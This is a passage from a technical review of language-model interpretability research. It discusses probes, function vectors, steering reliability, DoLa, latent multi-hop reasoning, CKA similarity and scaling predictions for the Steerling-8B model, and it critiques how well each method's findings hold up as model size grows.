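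A straight line may also be too simple a description. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data to fit curved representations of time and space, again in Llama 2 7B. A linear probe can recover dates from such a curve, but a good probe score doesn't show how the curve bends or whether its shape changes with model size.

### Vectors that make a model perform a task

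A model given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" can use the first two pairs to complete the third with an opposite. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small set of attention heads carries information about which task to perform. For each task, they averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts, then added up the averages for the most important heads to get what they called a function vector.

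To find those heads, they shuffled the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They also added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way up the model while it read new prompts. Because this changes what the model does, it tests more directly than a probe whether the model uses a representation.

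The table shows accuracy averaged over six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6B | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues tested only questions that each model could answer after ten correct examples, so the 70B model doesn't score higher simply because it can answer more questions. But GPT-NeoX did no better than GPT-J despite having over three times as many parameters, so the higher score of Llama 2 70B could come from its training as well as its size. As a control, Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's average residual-stream vector for the task instead of the function vector, and GPT-J scored only 9.5% without examples.

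In Llama 2 models of every size, the vectors worked best in the early to middle layers. The largest effect of any single head fell slightly, from 0.047 at 7B to 0.037 at 70B. The researchers used 20 heads at 7B and 100 at 70B to keep the share at about 2% of each model's heads, so these counts don't show how many heads each model needs.

Accuracy with the function vector didn't improve on every task at 70B. In one set of tests, the model had to transform the last word in a list. Accuracy on the past tense rose from 22% at 13B to 93% at 70B, but accuracy on translation into French fell from 32% to 13%. The 70B model reached 84% on the French task when it had ten examples, so it could do the task, but the vector captured less of what it needed.

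### The same methods in other model families

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and a related method on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Instead of adding a vector to the residual stream, the related method overwrites the stream with a vector taken from a prompt that contains examples. They tried every layer, but the results still varied greatly between families and sizes, and some families didn't improve at all.

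They also tested DoLa, which tries to make answers more factual by comparing the last layer with an earlier one. It decodes both layers with the logit lens and scores each word by

log(probability at the last layer / probability at the earlier layer)

The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so words that gain probability there are more likely to be right. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, using the best settings found for that model.

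| Model | Ordinary output | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The original DoLa paper reported results only for the Llama 1 family. A test on a 7B model from almost any other family would have revealed the problem without a 70B model. Da Silva and colleagues decoded each layer and found that right and wrong answers began to gain probability at the same layer, so DoLa's comparison with earlier layers provided little useful information.

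Average scores can also hide failures on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which a steering vector worked on average but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Vectors also often failed when the prompt's wording changed.

### Two-step questions answered without written reasoning

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested whether Llama 2 models at 7B, 13B and 70B recall an intermediate fact and whether they use it. In one of their prompts, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the unstated intermediate fact is that Stevie Wonder sang the song.

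To test recall, they changed the prompt so the description no longer referred to Stevie Wonder, for example by naming a different song. They then used the logit lens to check whether his name scored higher with the original description. To test use, they calculated how a small change that raised the name's score would affect the answer. If the model uses the intermediate fact, the change should bring its answer closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

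The first step, recall, became clearly more common as the models grew, but the second step, use, did not. For some types of question, more than 80% of prompts showed evidence of both steps, but on average the evidence for the second step was only moderate. The experiment supports improvement with size only for the first step, although a researcher who looked only at decoded activations would have concluded that two-step reasoning as a whole improves.

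The logit lens may decode some models better than others, which could account for part of the growth in recall. A small change to an activation also may not show what a large one would do. Pettyjohn and colleagues made a larger change by adding the missing fact to the residual stream, but the right answer remained unlikely at both 8B and 70B.

The choice of lens can also affect whether a hidden step is visible. A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may show the final answer at a layer where the model is still using the intermediate fact. Pettyjohn and colleagues credit this observation to Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who introduced the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens needs no such training, so repeating the Llama 2 recall test with it would help show how much of the trend depends on the logit lens.

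### Similar activations in models that reason differently

Researchers can also compare whole sets of activations without choosing a property to look for. Usama and Chang did this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold two models' activations, with one row per problem and the average subtracted from each column. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets match after rotation and rescaling.

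Among 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, internal representations looked more alike on problems the models tended to fail. CKA, a measure of this similarity, averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. When the researchers extended the test to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 0.901 and 0.839. Mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern at both scales. In the smaller models, CKA was 0.76 on the hard ones and 0.89 on the easy ones.

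Usama and Chang tested models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, only two of them above 14 billion. They describe the pattern as unchanged over three orders of magnitude in size, but their largest model is 48 times the size of their smallest, which is less than two orders of magnitude.

High CKA scores are also hard to interpret when there are far more dimensions than problems. For 200 problems, two sets of unrelated random vectors would score about 0.95 at a width of 4,096 and 0.98 at a width of 8,192. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The groups of hard and easy problems were similar in size (201 and 224), so the difference between their scores is more trustworthy than either score alone. A separate measure, based on which problems have the most similar activations, showed a difference in the same direction. In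 another comparison, untrained models scored higher than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612), so a high score doesn't show that two models have learned the same thing.

The remaining results don't extend to 70B. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and divided each model at the first layer where the probe beat chance. Similarity between models (CKA) averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process input should transfer between models better than findings about how they produce answers. This fits the success of function vectors in early and middle layers, but the study compared model families and didn't test the effect of size.

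Probes trained to predict whether one model's answers would be right were accurate 66% of the time on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probes relied on changed 1.5% of answers in a test limited to the five problems that all 14 models solved, and 5.5% in a larger test on eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. Usama and Chang take this as evidence that the models share the information but barely use it. However, a model can produce an answer without using information about whether that answer will be right, so removing information about the answer itself would be a better test of whether the models use what they share.

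### Predicting an 8-billion-parameter model from smaller ones

Researchers can measure a trend in small models and use it to predict the result in a larger one, instead of testing the larger model directly. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, which they designed to be interpretable from the start.

Steerling-8B has a concept module between its last layer and its output. The module splits the final vector into parts, many of them tied to named concepts, and the score of each output word is the exact sum of the parts' contributions. To train it, Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of only predicting the next one.

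They trained small models with and without the concept module, of both the diffusion and the ordinary next-word type, over a thousandfold range of compute. At each level of compute, they varied the model's size to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens. They then fitted the standard formula

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the small models. The prediction for Steerling-8B was within 0.11 nats of its actual loss, which corresponds to an error of about 12% in perplexity.

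Madsen and colleagues also tracked four measures of interpretability:

- how accurately the model predicts which concepts are present
- how cleanly it separates named concepts from other information
- how much of its output passes through the concepts
- how well its concept vectors match their labels

All four improved with compute, and results from the small models closely predicted three of them for Steerling-8B. The concept module made the models slightly less efficient, but this effect didn't grow with model size. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

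This shows that some internal measurements can follow predictable trends, but it may not apply to ordinary models. Steerling is trained to represent labelled concepts, so more compute should improve those measures much as it improves text prediction. An ordinary model isn't trained to do this, and its concepts don't have to pass through a layer that researchers designed. In the SAE experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger ordinary models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error.

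The prediction also stops at 8 billion parameters. The approach would be more informative if researchers fitted a trend to ordinary models below 7 billion parameters and published a prediction for a 70B model before measuring it. They could start with the place and date probes, which need little compute, provided the prediction covered the tests with missing countries and states as well as the ordinary scores.
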